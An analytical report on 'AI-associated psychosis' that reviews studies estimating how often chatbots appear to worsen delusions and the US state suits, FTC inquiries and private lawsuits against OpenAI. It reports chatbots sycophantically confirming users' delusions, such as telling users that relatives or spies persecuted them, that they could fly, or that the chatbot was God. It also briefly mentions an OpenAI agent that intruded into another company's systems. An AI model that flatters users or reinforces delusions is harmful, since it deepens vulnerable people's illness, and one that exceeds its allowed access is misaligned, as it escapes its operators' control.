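Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, warned in 2023 that chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. He and two colleagues later searched the records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with one Danish region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. Notes on 126 patients mentioned a chatbot or ChatGPT. For 38 of these patients, the notes suggested that chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in six.

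That is about one patient in 1,400 for any harm and one in 4,900 for delusions. The true figures could easily be higher, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "Gemini" or "Claude". Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg in Aarhus University's *New research*. The article also reports that such notes became more common over time. But some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot, and the increase in notes could come from more people using chatbots or more doctors asking about them.

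In October 2026, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger American search, covering 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The researchers looked for patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and found 28 in whom chatbot use seemed to have made psychosis worse. That is about one in 7,700 of all the patients. This rate doesn't measure how risky chatbots are for people with psychosis, because most of the 215,712 had other conditions and nobody knows how many used a chatbot.

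Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned only harmless chatbot use, such as looking up recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but doctors also ask more questions during a first episode, so they may be more likely to hear about a chatbot. Few of the 28 had been well before. Sixteen had already been in a psychiatric hospital and 25 had taken psychiatric medication.

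According to the paper, 24 of the 28 cases appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was the cause, because more than half of the study period came after the release and far more people were using chatbots by then.

### OpenAI's 560,000 users

The most widely quoted figure is OpenAI's estimate, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies this by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT then had to get about 560,000 people.

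The figure measures how many users seem ill. It would count a woman who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and tells ChatGPT about the voices she hears, even if ChatGPT calms her down and persuades her to ring her doctor.

Many people have psychotic disorders that no chatbot caused. England's national survey of psychiatric illness in 2014 estimated that about 0.7% of adults had had a psychotic disorder in the past year. At that rate, 800 million ChatGPT users would include 5.6 million with such a disorder, ten times OpenAI's figure of 560,000, without counting anyone with mania alone. If one in ten of them showed signs of it to ChatGPT in a given week, OpenAI would find its 0.07% even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT's users are younger on average than English adults and live all over the world. It also doesn't rule out harm, since some of the 560,000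 may be ill because of ChatGPT.

The detection method adds more uncertainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that 160,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. A program that catches 90% of them finds 144,000. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, it adds about 400,000 people, which brings the total to 0.07% of weekly users. Nearly three-quarters of the people counted would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that false positives are hard to avoid with events this rare, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. A less sensitive program could also miss many real cases.

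### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has come closer to measuring how its chatbot affects people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the study used Claude models to rate the conversations. The models rated 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, as having a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or making up information. They classified 0.048% as showing signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

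In some of the worst conversations, Claude told users that family members or intelligence services were persecuting them, and treated technical glitches as evidence. It distorted reality more often by agreeing with what users already believed than by inventing facts, which fits the experiments on sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues think 0.048% is probably too low, because a user who acts on a false belief may never return to tell Claude about it. It could also be too high as an estimate of delusions, because a distorted belief can be an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong idea about what an ex-girlfriend is thinking. The ratings are also fairly imprecise. On a four-level scale, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not follow a person over several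 weeks.

These estimates look more alike than they are:

| Source | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Danish records | 0.07% | Psychiatric patients whom a chatbot may have harmed in any way |
| Bergson and colleagues | 0.013% | Mental health patients whose psychosis a chatbot seems to have worsened |
| OpenAI | 0.07% | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% | Conversations with a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality |
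| Sharma and colleagues | 0.048% | Conversations with signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief |

Three of them are close to 0.07% by coincidence. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure, 0.013% of patients, "converges" with another OpenAI estimate, that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But there is no reason to expect a share of patients to match a share of messages, so neither figure supports the other.

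### Trigger, aggravation or subject matter

A chatbot might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen a delusion that had already begun, or only give a delusion its subject. In the last case, a man who would have believed the television was sending him messages believes it of ChatGPT instead. Psychiatrists have described delusions about machines for more than a century.

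Bergson and colleagues tried to sort their 28 patients along these lines. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18, become the focus of the delusion in six, and set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. These judgements are educated guesses, because they came from doctors' notes, which rarely record exactly what the chatbot wrote.

Illness can also cause heavy chatbot use. Someone who is manic sleeps little, talks a lot and has grand ideas, and a chatbot may be all they have to talk to in the middle of the night. A study that simply compared heavy users with light users would then find more psychosis among the heavy users even if chatbots were harmless. Loneliness could also increase both chatbot use and the risk of illness.

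A chatbot might also contribute to psychosis by keeping someone up all night, whatever it writes, because lack of sleep can bring on mania. If Ms. A became ill this way, a less sycophantic but equally absorbing chatbot might not have protected her, but one that stopped after three hours might have.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or even worsen psychosis. That is right about studies of patients, but there is other evidence. Experiments show that one-sided agreement can make healthy people more certain, chat logs show chatbots agreeing with delusions at great length, and clinicians who have read the conversations think they mattered. Pierre and colleagues point out that a chatbot can add to a person's delusion, whereas a television can't answer someone who has delusions about it. Chatbots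 have therefore probably made some people's delusions worse. The evidence that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker and comes from a handful of cases.

National statistics would reveal an effect of chatbots on psychosis only if it were large. In a typical European population, about 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, or about 1,600 people in a country the size of Denmark. If everyone there used a chatbot and it triggered psychosis in one user in 10,000 a year, there would be 600 extra cases, and psychiatrists would surely notice. At one in 100,000, there would be 60 extra cases, and the total can vary by more than that from year to year by chance. Among 900 million users, that lower rate would still mean 9,000 people a year.

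### Whether it is a separate condition

Some specialists avoid the press's term, "AI psychosis". Joseph Pierre, who treats such patients at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers "AI-associated psychosis" (UCSF, 2026), which doesn't imply that AI caused the psychosis. Moore and colleagues use the term "AI delusions", because psychosis usually involves more than a false belief.

The strongest argument for a separate diagnosis is that the reported cases look unusual. According to Au Yeung and colleagues, patients typically believe that the AI is conscious, that it loves them or that it has revealed a special truth to them. Hallucinations and the disorganised speech common in schizophrenia are rare. People with schizophrenia often withdraw from everyone, whereas these patients withdraw from other people but talk to the chatbot constantly. An official diagnosis might also prompt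 doctors to ask about chatbots and give researchers and regulators a standard way to count cases.

But this picture comes mostly from press stories and single case reports. A journalist is more likely to write about a man who can explain his theory and supply the transcript than about one who can't hold a conversation. Some of the difference from schizophrenia may therefore come from how the cases were chosen. The features also overlap with existing diagnoses such as delusional disorder, which involves delusions with few other symptoms. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) places the cases on a continuum with familiar psychotic disorders and treats the chatbot as a new source of stress acting on existing vulnerabilities.

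Au Yeung and colleagues also list the risks of stigma, of settling on a syndrome too early, and of drawing attention away from other harms, such as worsening eating disorders. They don't say outright whether the diagnosis should exist.

For now, the case against a new diagnosis seems stronger. Psychiatrists can diagnose a drug-induced psychosis partly because other evidence shows that the drug can cause one. Whether chatbots can cause psychosis is still in doubt. Most of the practical benefits of a new diagnosis are also possible without one. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists take a "technological history", much as they ask about alcohol, and hospitals could already record the answers in a standard form.

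### When chatbots help

Chatbots can also relieve mental illness. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, among American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those who used it improved significantly more than those on a waiting list. This is stronger evidence of cause than anything yet published on chatbots and psychosis. But the people on the waiting list got no attention, so the trial can't show that Therabot works better than, say, a weekly friendly phone call. Its results also don't apply to a general chatbot that someone uses alone.

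In the Danish records, notes on 32 patients described uses of ordinary chatbots that might have helped, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness. That is nearly as many as the 38 patients whom chatbots might have harmed. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, reports on a paper that mentions short-term relief from loneliness as a possible benefit of emotional conversations with chatbots, alongside harms as serious as self-harm.

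A chatbot could easily help many people with mild depression while harming a few who are becoming psychotic. Surveys suggest that about a quarter of American adults have used one for their mental health, so banning such conversations could do more harm than good. But the benefits don't excuse a company whose chatbot confirms delusions, since nothing suggests that lonely or depressed people need it to do so.

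### A study that could settle it

Researchers could ethically test a chatbot designed to discourage delusions. A company could randomly give half of its consenting users a version that challenges implausible beliefs and ends very long sessions, while the other half kept the ordinary version. Researchers would then check hospital records, also with the users' consent, for new cases of psychosis. Random assignment would make illness, loneliness and drug use about equally common in both groups at the start, so a clear difference in new cases would have to come from the chatbot.

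The trial would have to be very large. If the safer version leaves the rate of new psychosis at the usual 27 per 100,000 a year and the ordinary version doubles it, a one-year trial would need about 90,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the ordinary version raises the rate only to 30, the trial would need about five million people in each group. A company with 900 million weekly users could run the larger trial, but no university could.

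Such a trial would compare two chatbots, so it could miss any harm that both cause. It would also miss people who become deluded but never see a doctor. A cheaper study could follow patients at high risk of psychosis for a year or two, recording their symptoms, sleep and conversations. Bergson and colleagues call for prospective research that includes chat logs. Such a study would show whether heavy use usually begins before or after the first symptoms, which hospital notes written months later can't reliably show. It would not rule out every other explanation, but it could begin without a company's cooperation, because patients can download and share their own conversations.

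## How US authorities have acted on reports of chatbot harm

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, have acted without waiting for psychiatrists to find out whether chatbots cause psychosis, which may take years. Between August 2025 and October 2026, they went from writing letters about chatbots to suing OpenAI in nine states.

### Letters and questions

On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies, warning them that they would answer for harm to children. Reuters had just revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors.

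On 11 September the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions for its study of companion chatbots. It asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers, enforce age limits and make money from keeping users engaged. The FTC can issue such orders without suspecting a company of breaking the law. In June 2026 its chairman said the report on the study was still forthcoming, and the agency doesn't seem to have released it since. The states have therefore acted without this evidence, which may be the best any US authority has collected.

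Five days after the FTC's orders, three parents testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that chatbots had harmed their sons. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia had each lost a teenage son to suicide, and a mother from Texas said her son had begun to harm himself. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages.

### The letter on "delusional outputs"

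US authorities extended their concern to adults on 9 December 2025, when 42 state attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They listed five incidents in which people had died, three of them involving adults. In one, a 56-year-old man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. They also mentioned people who had gone to hospital with psychosis. Most of their evidence came from news reports, which can't show that a chatbot caused a death. They added that chatbots had harmed people "without prior vulnerabilities", the claim with the weakest medical evidence.

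The letter takes part of its definition of sycophancy almost word for word from OpenAI's account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update. Its definition of "delusional output" is much broader than the psychiatric meaning of "delusional" and covers anything a chatbot writes that is false or likely to mislead, including replies in which it presents itself as human. The refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented would meet this definition.

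The attorneys general made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. These are the main ones:

| Subject | What the companies should do |
|---|---|
| Tests | Test models for harmful outputs before release and publish the results |
| Outside checks | Accept independent audits that regulators can review, and let academics test models and publish without the company's approval |
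| Warnings | Keep a warning permanently on the screen where the user types |
| Incidents | Log them publicly, set response times (such as 24 hours for the most dangerous outputs) and notify users who saw harmful outputs |
| Recalls | Withdraw a chatbot if the company can't stop its dangerous outputs |
| Management | Keep decisions about safety separate from revenue, and make named executives responsible |
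| Children | Block outputs that encourage self-harm, violence, drug use or secrecy from parents |

Most of these are process rules of the kind Casper and colleagues recommend, and several would produce evidence that researchers lack. The broad definition makes others impractical. A company can't notify everyone who saw a harmful false statement, because it often doesn't know which statements were false. It could more easily search for replies that confirm a user's belief that someone is persecuting them. DelusionEval's automated scoring shows this is possible, although it makes a fair number of mistakes.

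The attorneys general thought the companies might be breaking general laws that require them to warn users of risks, keep defective products off the market, avoid unfair or deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy online. They also cited criminal laws against encouraging crimes or suicide, licensing rules for mental health advice, and laws in Maryland and Vermont on designing online services for children. The letter itself had no legal force, so a company that ignored it risked only a later investigation or lawsuit.

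### Florida's complaint

On 1 June 2026, Florida, which had signed the December letter, became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman as a defendant. Four of its ten counts rely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance (harm to the health or safety of the community).

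Florida alleges that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT agrees with users and draws them "deeper into delusions". The state says longer conversations give the company more training data and lead people to buy subscriptions. Its main example is Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT allegedly convinced that he had found a mathematical theory that could break modern encryption. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Brooks he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later reviewed the conversations and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

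The state also describes Eugene Torres, an accountant. ChatGPT allegedly told him he could fly if he truly believed it. A third man, Stein-Erik Soelberg, suspected his mother of poisoning him. ChatGPT allegedly told him he wasn't crazy, and he later killed her and himself. This is the Connecticut case from the December letter.

If the quotations are accurate, they are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. Florida's statistics are weaker. The state's complaint cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". But users had chosen to make those conversations public, and "yes" is often the right answer. The complaint also treats 45% as the share of chatbots' answers about world events that contain errors. That figure comes from the EBU's audit and includes answers with poor sourcing. The share with significant accuracy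 problems was less than half as high.

Florida calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate people. Six months earlier, the state had signed a letter saying that training chatbots on users' approval could make them sycophantic in ways their developers didn't intend. OpenAI gives the same explanation. Florida may not need to prove intent, because its statute treats a violation as wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged the problem since the spring of 2025, so it would struggle to claim that it didn't know about it after that.

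The state wants damages, an order to stop deceptive practices and warn users, and limits on collecting data from children under 13. It also wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The total would depend on how the court counted violations, with a maximum of $10 billion if it counted one for each of a million Florida users, or $1 million if it counted one for each of 100 misleading advertisements.

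### Eight suits in one day

Other states had been preparing too. In April 2026 the Iowa Attorney General asked for permission, in *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), to hire a private law firm to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. The firm would receive a share of any money the state won. This lets a small state take on a very large company without risking much of its budget, but it also gives the lawyers a reason to prefer a large payment over design changes that would make the chatbot safer.

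In June, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI. A subpoena is a demand for documents or testimony that, unlike a letter, a court can enforce. In August, state attorneys general (2026) again cited consumer protection law when they told OpenAI to preserve its records about a different matter, in which one of its AI agents intruded into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The FTC opened its own investigation that summer. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises press reports, says the agency is examining alleged unfair or deceptive acts and could order companies to hand over information. The investigation can lead to penalties, whereas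 the FTC's study of companion chatbots cannot by itself. The agency hasn't said which conduct it is examining, so the investigation may have little to do with delusions.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

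Some of the allegations go beyond harm to individual users. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes Idaho's claim that OpenAI has created "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". This claim is a poor fit for a consumer protection case and may distract a jury from better-documented allegations.

The attorneys general explained their strategy in Iowa (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Kris Kobach of Kansas said waiting for a national law would be "foolish" because members of Congress had introduced more than 150 AI bills and most had never reached a committee vote. Brenna Bird of Iowa said separate suits let each state use its own consumer fraud law. Mike Hilgers of Nebraska wanted Nebraska parents on the jury.

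Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, although the Trump administration wants to stop states from regulating AI. They rely on laws against deceiving customers, which apply to car dealers as much as to chatbot companies, so the federal government can't easily attack these laws as burdensome state AI rules.

### Why the states chose consumer protection law

A state that alleges deception mainly has to show that the company's claims or silence were likely to mislead a reasonable customer, whereas a family that sues over a death has to show that the chatbot probably caused it. Florida could therefore in principle win on its deception claim without proving that ChatGPT made anyone ill. It describes at length the delusions of three men, none of whom lived in Florida, to illustrate its claim that OpenAI falsely sold ChatGPT to Floridians as safe. Arizona also put deception first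 in its Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

Florida still has to identify something misleading, and it points to OpenAI's statements that safety is "core to our mission" and that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". The second is the better target because it can be tested. Courts often dismiss vague boasts as "puffery", meaning sales talk that no sensible customer relies on. Florida gives no example of OpenAI promising adults that ChatGPT would not encourage a delusion, so its case concerning adults depends mostly on the lack of a warning.

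An unfairness claim doesn't require a false statement, but Florida has to show that a practice causes substantial injury, that customers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Florida therefore still needs evidence of general causation, but it doesn't have to prove that the practice harmed a particular person.

Florida makes its case harder than necessary by arguing that the dangers of using ChatGPT outweigh any benefit. Hundreds of millions of people find ChatGPT useful, and a jury may well include some of them. The state would do better to focus on whether the harms of sycophancy outweigh its benefits. In some experiments, sycophancy makes people more extreme, and it isn't clear that customers prefer a more sycophantic chatbot.

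The negligence and product liability counts would also require Florida to prove that ChatGPT caused the injuries for which the state wants damages, much as a family would have to.

Penalties can also deter harms that victims never sue over. In the earlier worked example, a company skipped a $10 million safeguard because only 30% of harms led to a successful suit. If a state reliably added a penalty of at least $65 million each time the harm occurred, the company would install the safeguard. This matters a good deal for delusions, since a person who still believes the chatbot won't complain about it.

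These suits are the kind of enforcement that Khan, Chisholm and others recommend instead of, or alongside, new AI laws. In *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, EPIC welcomes Florida's case as proof that "No law has an AI exemption". If the states win, it will be harder to argue that existing law can't address these harms. But a statute could set the rule for every company in advance, while a lawsuit establishes what counts as unfair only after a company has acted, and nine state courts might give different answers.

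### The case against Meta

New Mexico had already shown that this approach could work against a technology company. In 2023 it sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, under its Unfair Practices Act. State investigators had opened accounts in the names of invented children and recorded the sexual messages adults sent them. The state could compare Meta's public statements about safety with these findings and the company's own documents, without having to prove that Instagram had made a particular child ill. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the law.

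*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that this approach won $942 million from Meta. Fortune reports that in August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state. The settlement must have encouraged other attorneys general, but it doesn't establish that the allegations against Meta were true.

The method should also work well on chatbots. An investigator can pose as a man who thinks his neighbours are watching him and record what ChatGPT writes. Psychiatrists can learn little from such tests about whether chatbots cause delusions, but a jury deciding whether a company described its product honestly mainly needs to know how the product behaves.

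The states have an easier case against OpenAI than against Meta in one respect. Meta could argue that Section 230 protected it because other people had written the harmful messages, but that defence is much weaker for OpenAI because ChatGPT writes its own replies. Florida may have been too ambitious in naming Altman as a defendant. The judge in New Mexico dropped Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from the case there in 2024, and Altman will probably ask for the same.

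### OpenAI's replies and likely defences

OpenAI responded to Florida by describing its protections for minors, including a tool that predicts a user's age, a more protective version of ChatGPT for anyone whose age is uncertain, and parental controls, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). Florida complains that free users don't have to prove their age. Both statements can be true, because predicting someone's age is different from checking their documents.

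In October OpenAI said that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to ChatGPT for Teens, which it had introduced in August. It also called for policies that apply to the whole industry. That is fair, since an order against OpenAI would not bind a small maker of companion chatbots that may be taking fewer precautions.

Fortune notes that all the incidents in the eight suits may predate ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that nobody knows whether the new version is safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, had said the week before that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended.

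OpenAI can answer concerns about delusions better with its newer models than with its public statements. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours far less often than GPT-4o. Such improvements could persuade a judge that a strict order about future versions is unnecessary, but they don't excuse earlier conduct, which could still be penalised. They might even help the states, because they suggest that a less sycophantic chatbot was feasible.

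OpenAI will probably also argue that its general statements about safety were puffery and that it warned people, since ChatGPT has long carried a short notice that it can make mistakes. A jury might think that notice enough for a wrong date in an essay, but users wouldn't learn from it that the chatbot may agree with a frightening idea for weeks. The company may also raise free speech. That defence would be stronger against an order dictating what ChatGPT may write than against penalties for false advertising, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

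By early December 2026, none of the state suits against OpenAI had produced a verdict, so all the allegations in them remained unproven.

### Children first

Most of these actions focus on children, although most people in published reports of chatbot-reinforced delusions are adults. The August letter, the FTC's study and the Senate hearing were all mainly about minors. Florida's three main examples of delusion involve adult men, but the most detailed order it seeks concerns data about children under 13. At the announcement in Iowa, West Virginia's attorney general praised AI's promise for medicine and defence but added that "it can't hurt our children."

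Authorities have good reasons to begin with children. Many children use chatbots when they are in distress. GAO's *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a November 2026 note from the office that audits the government for Congress, reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Children also have special legal protection, and juries will have little sympathy for a company that claims a right to flatter lonely children.

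But age checks and parental controls would not have helped Brooks, Torres or Soelberg. Protecting adults would require changing the ordinary version of ChatGPT, for instance by making it less likely to agree with implausible beliefs or by interrupting very long sessions. Florida's request for a general ban on unfair practices is broad enough for a judge to order such changes, but the state doesn't ask for them specifically. The December letter came closer to requesting them, since its demands for tests, audits and recalls applied to chatbots for users of every age. The states could put those demands into a settlement, which, unlike the letter, a court could enforce.

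## Private lawsuits over chatbot harm

Unlike a state that alleges deception, a family that sues over an illness or a death has to prove what caused it. Most private suits allege product liability and negligence. The plaintiff must show that a defective design or a missing warning caused an injury. Negligence, unlike strict product liability, also requires proof that the company owed a duty of care and was careless.

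### Michael Lines's claim

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death* (So, 2026) describes it as reportedly the first suit to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people. InternetUA's *ChatGPT переконував чоловіка, що він Ісус* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Ars Technica article, sets out the allegations.

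Doctors diagnosed Lines with bipolar disorder in 2024, and that autumn he told ChatGPT about the diagnosis and his medication. In February 2025, during a manic episode, he quarrelled with airline staff, who removed him from the plane. ChatGPT allegedly described this as a spiritual calling. Lines wrote that he feared he was delusional, but he says the chatbot kept developing the idea until he believed he was Jesus. In some conversations it advised him to get professional help. He later came to believe that ChatGPT was God and would appear to him, and it allegedly assured him this would happen soon. When it didn't, he used ChatGPT almost constantly, lost sleep and attempted suicide. OpenAI responded that its models encourage users to seek help in the real world, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026).

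In California, a product's design is defective if it fails either of two tests: the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater.

Lines would probably do best to challenge particular features. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), courts increasingly ask whether a feature works like a component of an ordinary product, without first deciding whether software in general is a product. Lawyers in earlier ChatGPT suits blamed its memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, habit of prolonging conversations and round-the-clock availability. Availability is a weak target because every website is available around the clock. Sycophancy is a better one because OpenAI showed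 in April 2025 that it could withdraw a sycophantic update within days.

The failure-to-warn claim depends on dates, because a company has to warn only of risks it knew about or could have discovered at the time. Lines's crisis began two months before OpenAI withdrew that update and admitted the problem. He can cite Østergaard's published warning from 2023, but internal OpenAI documents from that winter would help him more. He also has to show that a warning would have made a difference. OpenAI can reply that ChatGPT did sometimes tell him to get help and he carried on. But he also wrote that he feared he was delusional, so he may still have been open to a clear answer.

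The main dispute over duty will be what OpenAI could foresee. Lines had told ChatGPT his diagnosis, but probably no employee read the disclosure, and courts have not yet settled whether a company knows what a user tells its chatbot. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

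### Proving the cause

Causation is likely to be the hardest step. Lines was already manic on the plane, so he would struggle to show that ChatGPT triggered the episode, but he would only need to show that it made the episode worse. A company that worsens an existing illness is liable for the worsening, even if a healthier person would have come to no harm. The medical evidence also supports this claim better, since most of the patients Bergson and colleagues found already had symptoms that the chatbot amplified.

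Lines still has to show that the conversations were probably a substantial factor in what followed. An expert witness would usually list the possible causes and weigh them against his records. Here they include the natural course of mania, missed medication, lack of sleep, an old head injury and ChatGPT. A judge can exclude an expert whose method is unreliable. OpenAI will presumably argue that no study of patients has shown that chatbots worsen psychosis. If the judge agreed, the case could end before a jury heard it.

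Smokers who sued tobacco companies had much better statistics. Smoking makes lung cancer roughly 20 times as likely, so by the formula (*R* − 1)/*R*, the chance that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer is about 95%. Nobody has a comparable figure for chatbots, so Lines would have to rely on his own history and the chat log. The log could show, for instance, whether he or ChatGPT first suggested that God would appear to him. If ChatGPT did, and he then stayed awake waiting, his lawyers could trace the loss of sleep to a particular message.

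Damages also depend on causation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jury values all his losses at $1 million but finds that 60% of them would have happened anyway. That leaves $400,000, or $300,000 if the jury also holds him 25% at fault.

### The main cases

As of early December 2026, no private suit over a chatbot-reinforced delusion appears to have reached a verdict, and the cases that California has grouped together don't seem to have a trial date.

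| Case | Filed | Alleged harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Suicide of a 14-year-old boy | Settlement announced January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | Suicide of a 16-year-old boy | Grouped in San Francisco |
| Seven suits against OpenAI | November 2025 | Four deaths and three survivors' psychological injuries | Grouped in San Francisco |
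| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | December 2025 | Killing of Suzanne Adams by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg | Grouped in San Francisco |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | December 2025 | Soelberg's suicide | Going forward in federal court |
| *Lines v. OpenAI* | July 2026 | Delusions and a suicide attempt | Pending |

In February 2026 a California judge grouped 12 suits so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported this, while the Raine family and the bank representing Adams's estate opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Those two plaintiffs may have expected to reach trial sooner if their cases stayed separate. The order also paused all 12 cases until the court system assigned them a judge.

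Five of the eight suits in the original request concern deaths, and only two of the dead were under 18, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The private suits therefore involve adults more than the states' actions do. One surviving plaintiff is Allan Brooks, whose mathematical delusion Florida also cites as an example.

The Soelberg killings led to two suits over the same conversations. OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit brought for Soelberg's own estate because the state court was already handling the other one. Seeborg refused in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports his reasoning that ChatGPT might have contributed to one death but not the other, and that OpenAI might have known of one risk but not the other. The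 ruling was procedural, so neither estate has proved anything yet. Soelberg's estate has one advantage over Lines, which is that Soelberg died in August 2025, months after OpenAI publicly acknowledged the dangers of sycophancy.

Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, filed four more suits on 14 October 2026, the day eight states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law expects them to join the San Francisco group. Two of the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Tech Justice Law (2026) says Hill longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, which makes her case similar to that of Ms. A. In November, another suit alleged that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then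 helped her plan to murder him (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

Some plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a September suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that controlled her seizures (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Her parents may find causation easier to prove than Lines will. They have two advantages that someone who says a chatbot gradually encouraged a delusion lacks: doctors already know that stopping such a drug can be fatal, and the alleged advice is a single identifiable document.

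### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Megan Garcia, the mother who testified to the Senate, sued Character Technologies after her son's death. The company argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go forward, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports.

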